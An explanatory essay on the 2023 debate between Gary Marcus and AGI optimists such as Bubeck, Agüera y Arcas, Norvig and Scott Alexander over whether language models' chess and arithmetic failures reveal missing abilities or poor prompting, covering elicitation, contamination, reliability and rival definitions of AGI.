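# Do language models have abilities that tests miss? Gary Marcus and the AGI optimists in 2023

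## The dispute, the people and the terms

In 2023, researchers, critics and hobbyists argued about what the mistakes of language models show. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. The best known at the time were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, took elementary failures, such as illegal chess moves, as evidence that these programs were far from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad, flexible competence. Others answered that the models were already general or soon would be, or that the testers had asked their questions badly.

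*Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post from August 2023, gives the plainest example of the last of these answers. It describes six games played by the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. In two of them, the author talked to ChatGPT conversationally, and it could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one game and move 14 in the other. In the other four, the author sent a short fixed instruction and the complete record of the game before every turn. ChatGPT won two of those by checkmate and reached moves 20 and 33 in the others before it tried an illegal move.

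Only the text that the author typed had changed. Six games are too few to estimate how often the model breaks the rules, but they raise a question that recurs throughout the dispute. When a model fails a test, does it lack the ability, or did that particular test fail to bring it out? A success, in turn, may overstate what the model can do, because a reworded question can give away part of the answer.

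### The people and their positions

Marcus did much of this work with Ernest Davis, a professor of computer science at New York University and co-author of their 2019 book *Rebooting AI*. "Ernie and I like to break things," Marcus wrote in a June 2022 post, *What does it mean when an AI fails?* When GPT-4 came out, he wrote in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures* that it was amazing for its scores on standardized tests, but a failure because it was still untruthful and unreliable in the same ways as earlier models. He has since described himself, in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be*, as "at least modestly bullish on AGI", though he doubts that language models will lead there.

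Sébastien Bubeck led the Machine Learning Foundations group at Microsoft Research and had access to GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. He and his colleagues wrote *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper that called GPT-4 an early and incomplete version of an AGI system. He later moved to OpenAI, according to the Computer History Museum's *Sébastien Bubeck*.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there who had moved to Stanford, went further in the magazine *Noema*, where they argued the claim in their essay's title, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*.

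Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had entered the argument a year earlier. In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) took questions that Marcus had used to expose failures in GPT-2 and GPT-3, put them to a newer model, and found that it answered most of them. He expected each new batch of failures to disappear within a year or two. The next spring, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reported that GPT-4 got all 15 of the questions in Alexander's post right. Alexander said that none of this made Marcus wrong about the larger point. Marcus objected to Alexander's account of that point in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, complaining that Alexander had attributed the word "prove" to him when he had never said that the failures prove a dead end.

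People working in their spare time ran most of the chess tests and posted their games, screenshots and code. One of them, Grant Slatton, announced that GPT-4 could not play chess, then publicly reversed his position on GPT models in general. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher and casual player, connected a model to an online chess site and warned readers that the result was "a blog post not a research paper". Readers can easily inspect the evidence from such tests, but the testers seldom ran the controls that a laboratory study would include.

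"Optimist" is a loose label for everyone on this side. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig held that AGI had arrived. They granted that the models invent citations and botch simple arithmetic, but did not think these failures made the models less general, because they judged generality by the range of tasks a system can attempt. Alexander's argument was about a trend, and it could hold even if the models of 2022 were not general at all. The chess case study made an even narrower claim, that a model can have an ability that ordinary use does not bring out. A reader could accept that claim and still believe that AGI is many decades away.

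So the same illegal move matters differently to each position. It counts against Agüera y Arcas and Norvig only if general intelligence includes reliably following simple rules. It counts against Alexander if later, larger models keep making it, and against the chess case study if no fair way of prompting the model prevents it. Much of the dispute in 2023 consisted of people answering one of these positions with evidence about another.

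### The events of 2023

- 14 March: OpenAI announced GPT-4, in a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on a blog the same day.
- Later in March: Bubeck and colleagues published the "Sparks" paper, and Marcus replied a day later that nobody outside could test its main claim.
- 27 May: a pseudonymous Twitter user posted a thread in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose legal chess moves very late in a game, with the position and the legal moves written into the question.
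- August: the chess case study appeared.
- 18 September: OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and Slatton (2023) reported the same day that it played chess at about 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player.
- October: *Noema* published the essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, and about a week later Marcus and Davis answered it in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023).

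The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna also criticized the *Noema* essay, in an episode of their podcast on October 23. In *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, Bender and Hanna (2023) called the essay's claim a maze of hype and moving goalposts. A nearly identical exchange began early in 2026, when a commentary in *Nature* declared that AGI had arrived. As Salvaggio (2026) summarized it in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, the commentary argued that language models meet the standard by which we credit humans with general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that the commentary had confused high benchmark scores with flexibility in the real world.

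### How a language model produces an answer

A token is the chunk of text that a model reads and writes as a unit, often a word or part of one. OpenAI's announcement of its model, *GPT-4*, puts 32,768 tokens at about 50 pages. During training, the model receives existing text and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, it chooses a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

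Bubeck described one effect of this procedure that users can see in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast recorded in the month of GPT-4's release. When asked which single digit to change in a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 so that the result changes in a given way, a person would try several digits before replying. GPT-4 named one more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, so it went on to produce justifications for that answer.

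Predicting text is also a different aim from doing a task well. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, began a game with a joke opening in which White brings the king out on the second move. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, brought out its own king, one of the worst replies available. Carlini guessed that people who open this way are seldom serious and that their opponents usually join in. If so, the model correctly predicted a typical reply, and its bad move is weak evidence of how well it could play.

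Even the way text is split into tokens can make a model look ignorant. In chess notation, O-O means castling kingside and O-O-O means castling queenside. When one of Carlini's colleagues castled kingside, the text sent to the model ended in O-O. The model added "-O", which changed its opponent's move instead of making one of its own. Carlini fixed this by adding a space after the move.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, which may include a question, instructions, worked examples or data. A user can set a new task by describing it in the prompt or by showing a few inputs with the right outputs, without retraining the model or changing its internal numbers. Researchers call this in-context learning. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig considered it an especially important sign of generality because it extends a model's range to anything a user can describe.

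In *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, the author told the model that it was a grandmaster playing black and would get the current record of the game before each move, and asked it to reply with its next move and no commentary. The record was a plain numbered list of moves, close to PGN, the standard text format for chess games. The author supposed that this format helped because it resembled the game records in the training data, which people rarely interrupt with conversation.

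That guess depends on the difference between completion models and chat models. A completion model continues whatever text it gets, so it may respond to a question by answering it or by adding more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. A chat model has been trained further to answer in conversation. OpenAI did this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge sample answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's abilities seemed to come mainly from the training before RLHF. RLHF did not improve its exam results and, without active effort, made them worse. But before RLHF, the model needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions".

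Slatton used this difference to explain his change of mind about chess, proposing that the chat models fail where "the pure completion model succeeds". But gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was not quite a pure completion model, because OpenAI had tuned it to follow instructions, though users could still give it a bare list of moves to continue. Its training data may also have contained a different amount of chess from GPT-4's, which OpenAI did not disclose. Comparing the two models therefore cannot show that chat training alone made GPT-4 worse at chess.

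### Benchmarks and elicitation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, one of the benchmarks in OpenAI's announcement, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams written for people, and reported that it scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom tenth.

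Both sides distrusted these scores for much the same reason: a score means less if the questions or their answers were in the training data, which is called contamination. Bubeck said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests from Google, had put a code in their files to detect contamination, and that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. He concluded that testers should ask creative, difficult questions that nobody could find online. Marcus went further, arguing that because the training data was secret, outsiders could not check a claim of general intelligence at all. Bubeck's remedy answers part of this objection, since a new question cannot have been in the training data word for word. But without seeing the data, nobody can tell how close the most similar question in it was.

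Benchmark results also depend on elicitation, the choice of prompt, format and procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance. More effort does not always improve results. In the tests behind his first, negative verdict, Slatton gave GPT-4 long instructions and descriptions of the board and let it reason step by step, but it still lost badly to a chess engine that looked one move ahead. Willison (2024) described how the blogger Dynomight later brought the chat model GPT-4o almost up to the standard of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, chiefly by including three worked examples and having the model repeat all the earlier moves before choosing its own. GPT-4o played much worse with a plain prompt.

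Good elicitation is evidence of capability, which means being able to do a task under some fair conditions. Reliability is a stricter standard and means doing the task nearly every time under ordinary conditions. When Marcus and Davis answered the *Noema* essay, they complained largely about reliability. They wrote that current models could not "even reliably follow the rules of chess", although the training data presumably explained those rules in full. In one of the case study's games, ChatGPT played 32 legal moves and then tried to capture its own queen, which showed a good deal of capability but still failed the test Marcus and Davis had in mind.

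## Marcus's argument from simple failures

By the time Marcus and Davis complained that language models could not reliably follow the rules of chess, Marcus had been making the same kind of argument for almost four years. He never published it as a list, but it comes to five steps:

1. The text that a language model learns from states the rules of chess, or of multiplication, many times over.
2. The model can recite the rules when someone asks for them.
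3. The same model breaks them when it plays or calculates.
4. So it has not formed a usable model of chess or multiplication.
5. So more data and more size will not supply what is missing.

Anyone with an account can see ChatGPT recite the rules of chess and break them. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025), Marcus described asking ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight. It answered no and correctly explained that only the knight jumps. A reader had sent him a game in which ChatGPT's queen did jump a knight. One game shows that this happens, but not how often. Because the companies keep their training data secret, we can only infer that it includes the rules, but hardly anyone would dispute that.

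The claim that no usable model has formed is riskier, because it requires inferring what is inside a program from what the program does. The claim about data and size requires a still larger inference, from one year's programs to all their successors.

Marcus argues that language models lack a world model, or cognitive model, which is a lasting internal record of some set of things that the system updates as they change. An ordinary chess program records which piece is on each square and updates the record after every move. An ant keeps track of its own position as it wanders, so it can walk straight home. Marcus argues that a language model can get through a chess opening without such a record because thousands of web pages contain the same first moves. He expects it to start making illegal moves in the middle of the game, when there are billions of possible positions.

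Marcus's own footnotes cite a paper that offers a rival explanation. In it, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt argue that language models can encode small sets of simple facts faithfully and still fail to decode them, so a model can give a wrong answer even when it contains the right information. Marcus's intuition is that the encoding will also break down as the facts become more numerous and complex. If he is wrong, a model could have an accurate record of the board and still move a queen through a knight.

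Copying familiar games does not fully explain ChatGPT's chess either. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a game in which the author deliberately played a bizarre opening, and ChatGPT still made only legal moves until it gave checkmate on move 19. That game is very unlikely to have been in ChatGPT's training data. The author concluded that ChatGPT fully understood the rules, but one game is weak evidence for that.

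### How the argument changed between 2020 and 2025

Marcus first made the argument in *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, a January 2020 essay for The Gradient that used examples about trophies and cookies. He treated OpenAI's GPT-2 as a test of an old philosophical question about how much the mind gets from experience. John Locke held that it gets nearly everything that way. Marcus belongs to the opposing tradition, which holds that people start with built-in structures for language, objects, space and time. OpenAI had built almost no such structure into GPT-2 and had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text.

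GPT-2 wrote fluently and stayed on topic. But when Marcus described putting two trophies on a table and then adding another, it gave the total as five. It correctly gave Greek as the language of someone who grew up in Athens, but it gave the expected language for only one of five less famous places, Figueres in Spain. Its answers also changed between runs. It gave the language of a man from Delphi as Greek, Latin or Coptic Arabic, depending on the run.

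The error about the trophies is harder to excuse than some of the others, which came from poor tests. Alexander pointed out in *My Bet* that people from Trenton, New Jersey, rarely tell other Americans, in English, that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish", which Marcus had marked as an error, was a sensible way to continue the sentence.

Marcus argued that predicting words is only one part of comprehension, and that GPT-2 did not keep track of what had happened to the trophies. He concluded only that it was time "to consider investing in different approaches". A month later, in *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) proposed one such approach, a hybrid system that would combine learning with explicit knowledge and reasoning, built around cognitive models.

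That August, *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) reported the same weaknesses in a model trained on far more text. OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis suspected that similar sentences in stories often end that way.

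Marcus and Davis also anticipated the objection that they had worded their questions badly. GPT-3 got the juice question right when a longer prompt explained the task and offered two answers, a dangerous mixture or a safe one. But they argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. The success was also weak evidence, since random guessing between two options would be right half the time.

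GPT-4 did not change Marcus's mind. In March 2023 he judged it quantitatively but not qualitatively better than its predecessors, and complained that OpenAI's secrecy kept outsiders from predicting its failures.

In October 2023, Marcus disputed the paper *GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* in *Math is hard*. The researchers had trained a model, MathGLM, on 50 million arithmetic records and reported almost 100% accuracy on multi-digit arithmetic. However, its accuracy was about 85% on five-digit multiplication and fell as the numbers got longer. ChatGPT scored about 5%. Marcus pointed out that a pocket calculator scores 100% because its makers gave it a procedure for multiplying. He concluded that the language model "never induces such an algorithm" and does well only on problems that resemble its training examples.

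This is better evidence than the queen and the knight, because the researchers built the training data themselves and measured success rates. But falling accuracy does not show that the model lacks the procedure. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the method taught in school takes 25 single-digit products. A pupil who knows the method perfectly but gets each product right only 99.4% of the time will get the whole answer right about 86% of the time (0.994 to the power of 25), ignoring mistakes in the addition. With ten-digit numbers, which need 100 products, that falls to about 55%. A teacher would have to look at the working to tell this pupil from one who has no method.

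Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist interviewed in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit multiplication, while o1, a newer model trained to reason before answering, struggled mainly beyond nine digits. Alexander could cite this improvement, although Marcus could reply that o1 still had a limit.

By June 2025 chess had become Marcus's main example. At his request, Mathieu Acher, a computer scientist in France, tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and got it to attempt illegal moves after as few as four moves. In one game o3 tried to move a pawn that was shielding its own king from the black queen.

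Marcus also drew a stronger conclusion. He had taken the failures of 2020 as a reason to consider other approaches, but in 2025 he wrote that language models never form proper world models of anything. His further reason was that nobody can point to the place where a language model stores and updates information about a particular person. But researchers may have failed to find it. He allowed one exception, a model that appeared to represent the board in Othello, and admitted in a footnote that under a broad enough definition, any sort of model might count as a world model.

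### Why he measures reliability

Marcus's practical reason is easy to accept and doesn't depend on what happens inside the model. People who rely on an answer need to know that it is right, and they can't be sure of that from a model's best performance. He contrasted multiplication with free throws in basketball, where making 70% is respectable. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he wrote that he would not entrust global infrastructure to a system that cannot do arithmetic.

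He also uses reliability to judge whether a system has learned a general rule. A system that has the rule should apply it to strange cases as well as familiar ones, whereas a system that works by resemblance should do worse as cases become less familiar. We therefore can't tell the two apart from an impressive result on a familiar problem. This reasoning is less secure, because people who know a rule also make mistakes. Marcus answers that they make different kinds of mistakes, since no experienced chess player would try to jump a queen over a knight.

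Measuring reliability requires a success rate over many questions, but Marcus has mostly offered single examples. He explained why in his first reply to Alexander, in June 2022. He and Davis had tried about 150 examples on GPT-3 and 14 on the image generator DALL-E 2, through people who had access. Marcus wrote that such testing could give them only "a pretty good hunch".

Reliability is a hard standard to apply without a number. Davis wrote in *Mathematics, Word Problems, Common Sense, and Artificial Intelligence* that, as of May 2023, no AI could reliably solve elementary mathematical word problems. Whether a program that solved nine in ten would refute him depends on what "reliably" means.

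### Alexander's objection

Alexander replied to Marcus in a second post on Astral Codex Ten, "Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling", which began by comparing the size of the models with that of the human brain. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and GPT-3 had about 100 billion. Alexander used a figure of 100 trillion for the brain, though he called that figure irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and could reason a little, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and could reason noticeably better. Alexander could not see how this showed that a brain-sized system would fail.

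He also doubted that silly mistakes reveal a missing world model. He put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether the child had a world model. He then quoted the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria's interviews with Uzbek peasants. Luria told one man that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. The man would not say what color the bears there were because he had not seen them.

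Alexander suggested that people begin with pattern-matching and that logical reasoning develops out of deeper and deeper layers of it. A large enough network might develop reasoning in the same way. He gave this about a 50% chance of being true.

One child's answers to a short list of questions can't show how GPT-3 compares with children. But they do weaken Marcus's inference, because the child presumably keeps track of the world around her and still gets many of the questions wrong. They don't settle whether GPT-3 keeps track of anything. Luria's question about bears is a worse comparison, because the peasant refused to reason from something he had only been told, while GPT-3 accepted the story about the juice and wrote that the drinker died.

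In his second reply, Marcus said that the comparison with untutored people missed the point, because AGI should do better than people where people are weak. Making the same arithmetic errors as people would not qualify a system as AGI. This is a fair answer about what should count as AGI, but it doesn't address the question about the child, which was whether a wrong answer shows that the world model is missing.

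Alexander and Marcus agreed on how to state part of their difference, and Alexander compared their estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228*. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, and Marcus gave 10%. For AGI without explicit symbol manipulation, which Marcus favors, Alexander gave 66% and Marcus gave 20%.

### Whether Marcus's reply could turn out false

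Marcus granted that newer models were more likely to get any given question right, but he said the same kinds of problem persisted. He and Davis had sorted GPT-3's errors under six headings, including physical reasoning, social reasoning and keeping track of objects, and he asked whether anyone would seriously claim that a newer model had solved any of them. Davis added that Alexander had retested only questions the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any answers that had become worse. When Davis retested the full set, he found a modest improvement, though some answers were worse.

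The psychologist Steven Pinker defended Marcus's practice of asking new questions. He saw the questions as tests of the hypothesis that human language works the way GPT-3 does. Scientists can devise new tests as they learn more, so Marcus was not necessarily moving the goalposts. But Pinker treated how to build better AI as a separate engineering question, because a machine can match or exceed a natural ability while working differently, as airplanes do. In his view, a strange error can be good evidence that GPT-3 does not think like a person, but it is much weaker evidence about what its successors will be able to do.

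A single new error might be enough to make "the kinds of problem persist" true as a claim about engineering, in which case only a perfect model could refute it. In June 2022 Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find many reasoning failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to, so the bet could not have resolved their disagreement.

Marcus said he would post a video admitting he was wrong if GPT-10 were just a bigger GPT-3 and could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters. But such a model may never exist, because developers change their methods as well as the size of their models. In a later comment on Astral Codex Ten, Marcus summarized his 2022 claim as one about "pure scaling of training data", so a model that improves through other kinds of training would not necessarily contradict it.

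In July 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reported that GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes from Scott Alexander's 2022 bet with a reader. Marcus, in *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, conceded the bet but warned that prompts published years earlier could have entered the training data. He ran a better test by asking GPT-4o for a new scene of five figures, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear. The model failed four times in a row.

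In less than an hour, Marcus found half a dozen errors that he thought a teenager could see. He predicted that people would still find such errors easily at the end of 2027 because of limits built into language models. The prediction is clearly testable, since it gives a date and a rough measure of effort, but if it comes true, that will not establish the cause. Alexander had admitted that GPT-4o still failed on one harder scene, and compared the problem to a person trying to hold a long instruction in working memory.

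In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize, an organization that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, reported that Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the state of each game and what the controls did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily" vindicating that an OpenAI product explicitly created and used symbolic world models.

It does support his view that capable systems need them. But if Astra is a language model that learned to do this in training, it also contradicts his statement from the previous year that language models never form them. Marcus noted that outsiders knew too little about how Astra worked to tell which description was right. He wrote that the key question was how robust the ability was. Two months later, Marcus (2026) repeated in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that language models had lacked reliability,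 but allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving".

### Three conclusions from one illegal move

When ChatGPT jumps its queen over a knight, that doesn't show that it cannot play legal chess. To support that claim, a tester would have to try every fair way of asking and see ChatGPT fail each time. A few complete, legal games are enough to refute the claim, and GPT-3.5 had already played some in the chess case study.

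A much safer conclusion is that ChatGPT does not reliably play legal chess. The illegal move is direct evidence for this, and no single good game can refute it. The rate of illegal moves still has to be measured, and it will depend on the prompt and on how far the game has gone.

The third possible conclusion is that no language model will ever play chess reliably. One bad move by one model is very weak evidence for that. Stronger support would have to be a reason why this kind of training cannot produce a world model, or evidence that progress is running out. Marcus has argued for both, and he told Hoffmann in the interview *'Not on the Best Path'* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Showing that would take measurements across a series of models. A larger model of the same kind that played legally in game after game would refute the conclusion about chess.

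Marcus sometimes moves from one of these claims to another within a sentence. In June 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT "can approximate the game of chess, but it can’t play it reliably", and he attributed this to its never forming a proper model of the board and the rules. A reader can agree that ChatGPT plays unreliably but reject his explanation. Alexander's position in 2022 was close to this. He expected GPT-4 to make plenty of mistakes, but gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning questions like Marcus's.

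## The optimists' argument from breadth, and what counts as general intelligence

Marcus argued from language models' mistakes that something was missing inside them. Bubeck, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig started from the range of things the models could do, and treated the mistakes as flaws in a system that was already general, or nearly so. Their inference also has a weak point. In people, skill in one field is some evidence of skill in others, but a program trained on much of the internet might do a thousand tasks passably because its training data covered them all, and then fail at one the data didn't cover.

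### How Bubeck and his colleagues tested GPT-4

"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" takes its idea of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, which describes a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Bubeck and his colleagues put little weight on benchmarks because the questions might have been in the training data. They made up their own tasks in many fields, including mathematics, coding, medicine and law (*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). They typed in a task, read the answer and followed up with another task. They acknowledged that this approach was informal and subjective, and said it was closer to psychology than to machine learning.

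In one test they asked GPT-4 how to make a stable pile from a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, resting the laptop on them, and putting the bottle and the nail on top. In another they asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing diagrams in code. The drawing was crude but recognizable. They then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked for code to put it back, and GPT-4 placed the horn on the head.

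Putting the unicorn's horn back is better evidence than the drawing itself. GPT-4 might have learned to draw a similar animal from somebody's code, but to replace the horn it had to work out which shape in this drawing was the head. But Bubeck and his colleagues chose which exchanges to print, and a few successes don't show how often GPT-4 would have failed the egg-stacking problem.

Bubeck and his colleagues did count planning among GPT-4's main limitations. When GPT-4 had to answer problems like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately, it got only 58% of them right, although every number had a single digit. It did much better when they had it write out the steps. They also asked for a short poem whose last sentence repeated the words of the first in reverse order. GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first sentence, which made no sense when reversed. A person would choose the first sentence with the last one in mind.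 The researchers blamed such failures on the way GPT-4 writes, one token at a time.

Marcus reminded readers of that admission in his reply, but he had two larger complaints. One was that the phrase "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI ruled out almost nothing. He asked whether a calculator would qualify, or Siri, or the early chatbot Eliza. The calculator is an unfair comparison, because you can't give it a problem like how to stack eggs. But he was right that the claim is hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on incompleteness.

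His more serious complaint was that the training data was secret, so outsiders could not check whether the tasks were new to GPT-4. Davis had also told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to the data, so a question might be new only the first time anyone typed it. Outsiders could show neither that GPT-4 had worked out the egg problem itself nor that it had copied the answer. Other researchers could not repeat the tests on the same program, because Bubeck's team had used a version of GPT-4 from before its release.

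Talia Ringer, a professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper "shows some interesting phenomena and then makes some really over-the-top claims".

### The argument in *Noema*

Seven months later, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made the bolder claim that the models already had general intelligence. Their argument began with the limits of earlier programs. MYCIN, from the 1970s, diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment, SYSTRAN translated text, and IBM's Deep Blue played chess. Later neural networks learned from data, and some learned several tasks, but engineers had chosen every task in advance and collected examples for it.

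The optimists argued that the models of 2023 were general in five ways. They covered any topic that people had written about online. They performed many kinds of task, from summarizing text to providing customer support. Some handled images, sound or video as well as text. They conversed in dozens of languages and translated between pairs for which the training data contained no example translations. Users could also instruct them in something new, for instance by explaining that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters and asking for some.

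Most of the argument depends on this in-context learning. Without it, a skeptic could attribute the models' wide range of topics and tasks to the wide range of their training data.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also argued that a system can be general without working well. ENIAC, completed in 1945, was slow, unreliable and hard to use, and had very little memory. Yet historians call it the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which its predecessor, the Differential Analyzer, did not allow. The two expected people to look back on the models of 2023 in the same way, as the first true examples of AGI. They thought that removing every flaw, including those people share, would take a superintelligence, which they saw as a separate goal from AGI.

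ENIAC does show that a machine can be both general and bad. But computer science has an exact definition of generality, which the study of intelligence lacks. A universal computer can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. This idea comes from Alan Turing. Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, doubted that Turing would have applied it to intelligence. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig offered a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes-or-no test. They also wrote that there was a meaningful break between narrow and general intelligence, but a scorecard doesn't show where that break is.

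They conceded that a model that passes a law exam may not be able to handle related questions and tasks, though we would assume that a person who passed could. A model's training, they wrote, is often narrowly tuned to the kinds of question on the test. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had made a similar point in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* summarizes his view as being that benchmarks measure skill, and that enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. If so, a long list of high scores is weaker evidence of generality in a model than in a person, and the optimists' argument again depends on how well the models do at tasks that really are new.

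Agüera y Arcas and Norvig attributed other people's reluctance to agree with them to four causes: distrust of the metrics, loyalty to rival theories, a wish to keep human beings special, and worry about the economy. They put Marcus under rival theories, because he believes that AGI needs machinery for manipulating symbols. They distinguished two kinds of criticism based on such theories. A prescriptive critic insists that AGI must be built in a certain way. An empirical critic predicts that a system built in any other way won't work, and has to give up the prediction if such a system passes a well-constructed test. This is a reasonable answer to Marcus's theory, but it doesn't address his examples, such as a model moving a queen through a knight in chess, which are failures of performance regardless of how the model was built.

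### Marcus and Davis's answers

Marcus and Davis disputed the claim that the models could competently perform "pretty much any information task" that can be done in language and measured. They listed tasks at which they thought the models fell short, such as cross-examining a hostile witness and reading a full-length book with understanding, and added that one of their children, aged nine, was better at five-digit multiplication. Cross-examination may fall outside the claim because there is no agreed way to score it, but multiplication can be scored and falls within it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig could reply that they had already acknowledged that the models make simple arithmetic mistakes, but they would then have to call a model competent at tasks that include primary-school arithmetic it gets wrong.

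The two critics also complained that the essay had lowered the bar for AGI. They asked Shane Legg on X whether he accepted his Google colleagues' argument. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, helped to coin the term AGI and is more optimistic about it than the critics are. By their account, he answered diplomatically but agreed that the bar had dropped.

Their next objection was that engineers often find many uses for something they built for one purpose. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to be good for training neural networks and mining cryptocurrency, and the World Wide Web grew from a way of sharing scientific papers into a place to shop, but neither is an AGI. The analogy misses part of the *Noema* argument, because people had to write new software for each new use of a graphics chip, whereas a user can give a language model a new task in a sentence. It works better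 against the comparison with ENIAC, which was also a general-purpose machine but which nobody considers generally intelligent. Being general-purpose is therefore not enough, and the optimists also have to show that the models are good at what they do.

Marcus and Davis found a logical error in the claim that the models had achieved the most important parts of AGI. "Until we get to the finish line, we can't know the route," they wrote. Some parts may exist already, but true AGI might depend on planning with detailed world models, which language models were weak at. The judgment about ENIAC was easy to make in hindsight because later computers worked on similar principles, but nobody in 2023 could know whether a later AGI would work like ChatGPT. By the same reasoning, Marcus can't be sure that AGI will need explicit symbols.

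They also argued that if language models were AGI, everyone would use them for everything, but people working on robotics, planning and games mostly used other methods. This argument seems too strong. An accountant has general intelligence and still uses a spreadsheet, because a specialized tool can be cheaper and more accurate than a generally intelligent worker.

### Turning a definition into a test

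Marcus had tried to pin the term down a year before. In 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it. He defined AGI as "flexible and general" intelligence that is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's, and proposed five tasks:

- Watch a movie and explain accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motives.
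- Read a novel and reliably answer questions of the same kind.
- Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
- Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, or by talking to a user who is not an expert.
- Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029. Others added to the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the challenge in Fortune, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. A week after the first offer, Musk had not answered, but Legg had replied that he was happy with the definition.

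The next year, Legg defined AGI differently, as performance better than a typical person's on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He thought it was not far off. He added that some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would not pass, which he saw as a sign of how much progress there had been. Marcus (2023) compared Legg's new definition to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven. Most people are bad at long multiplication, he wrote, but he would not buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person.

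Legg's version is easier to meet in one way, because it leaves out reliability and requires only more than typical skill. But it covers "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so a model that did well on exams but badly at following a film would not qualify. Marcus's calculator sets a stricter standard than his own definition, which required at least human reliability.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023 to grade AI systems' skill and range separately. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes their six levels of skill, "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman", and their separate label for whether a system is narrow or general. In much of the quarrel over the *Noema* essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were pointing to the models' range, while Marcus and Davis were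 pointing to their level of skill.

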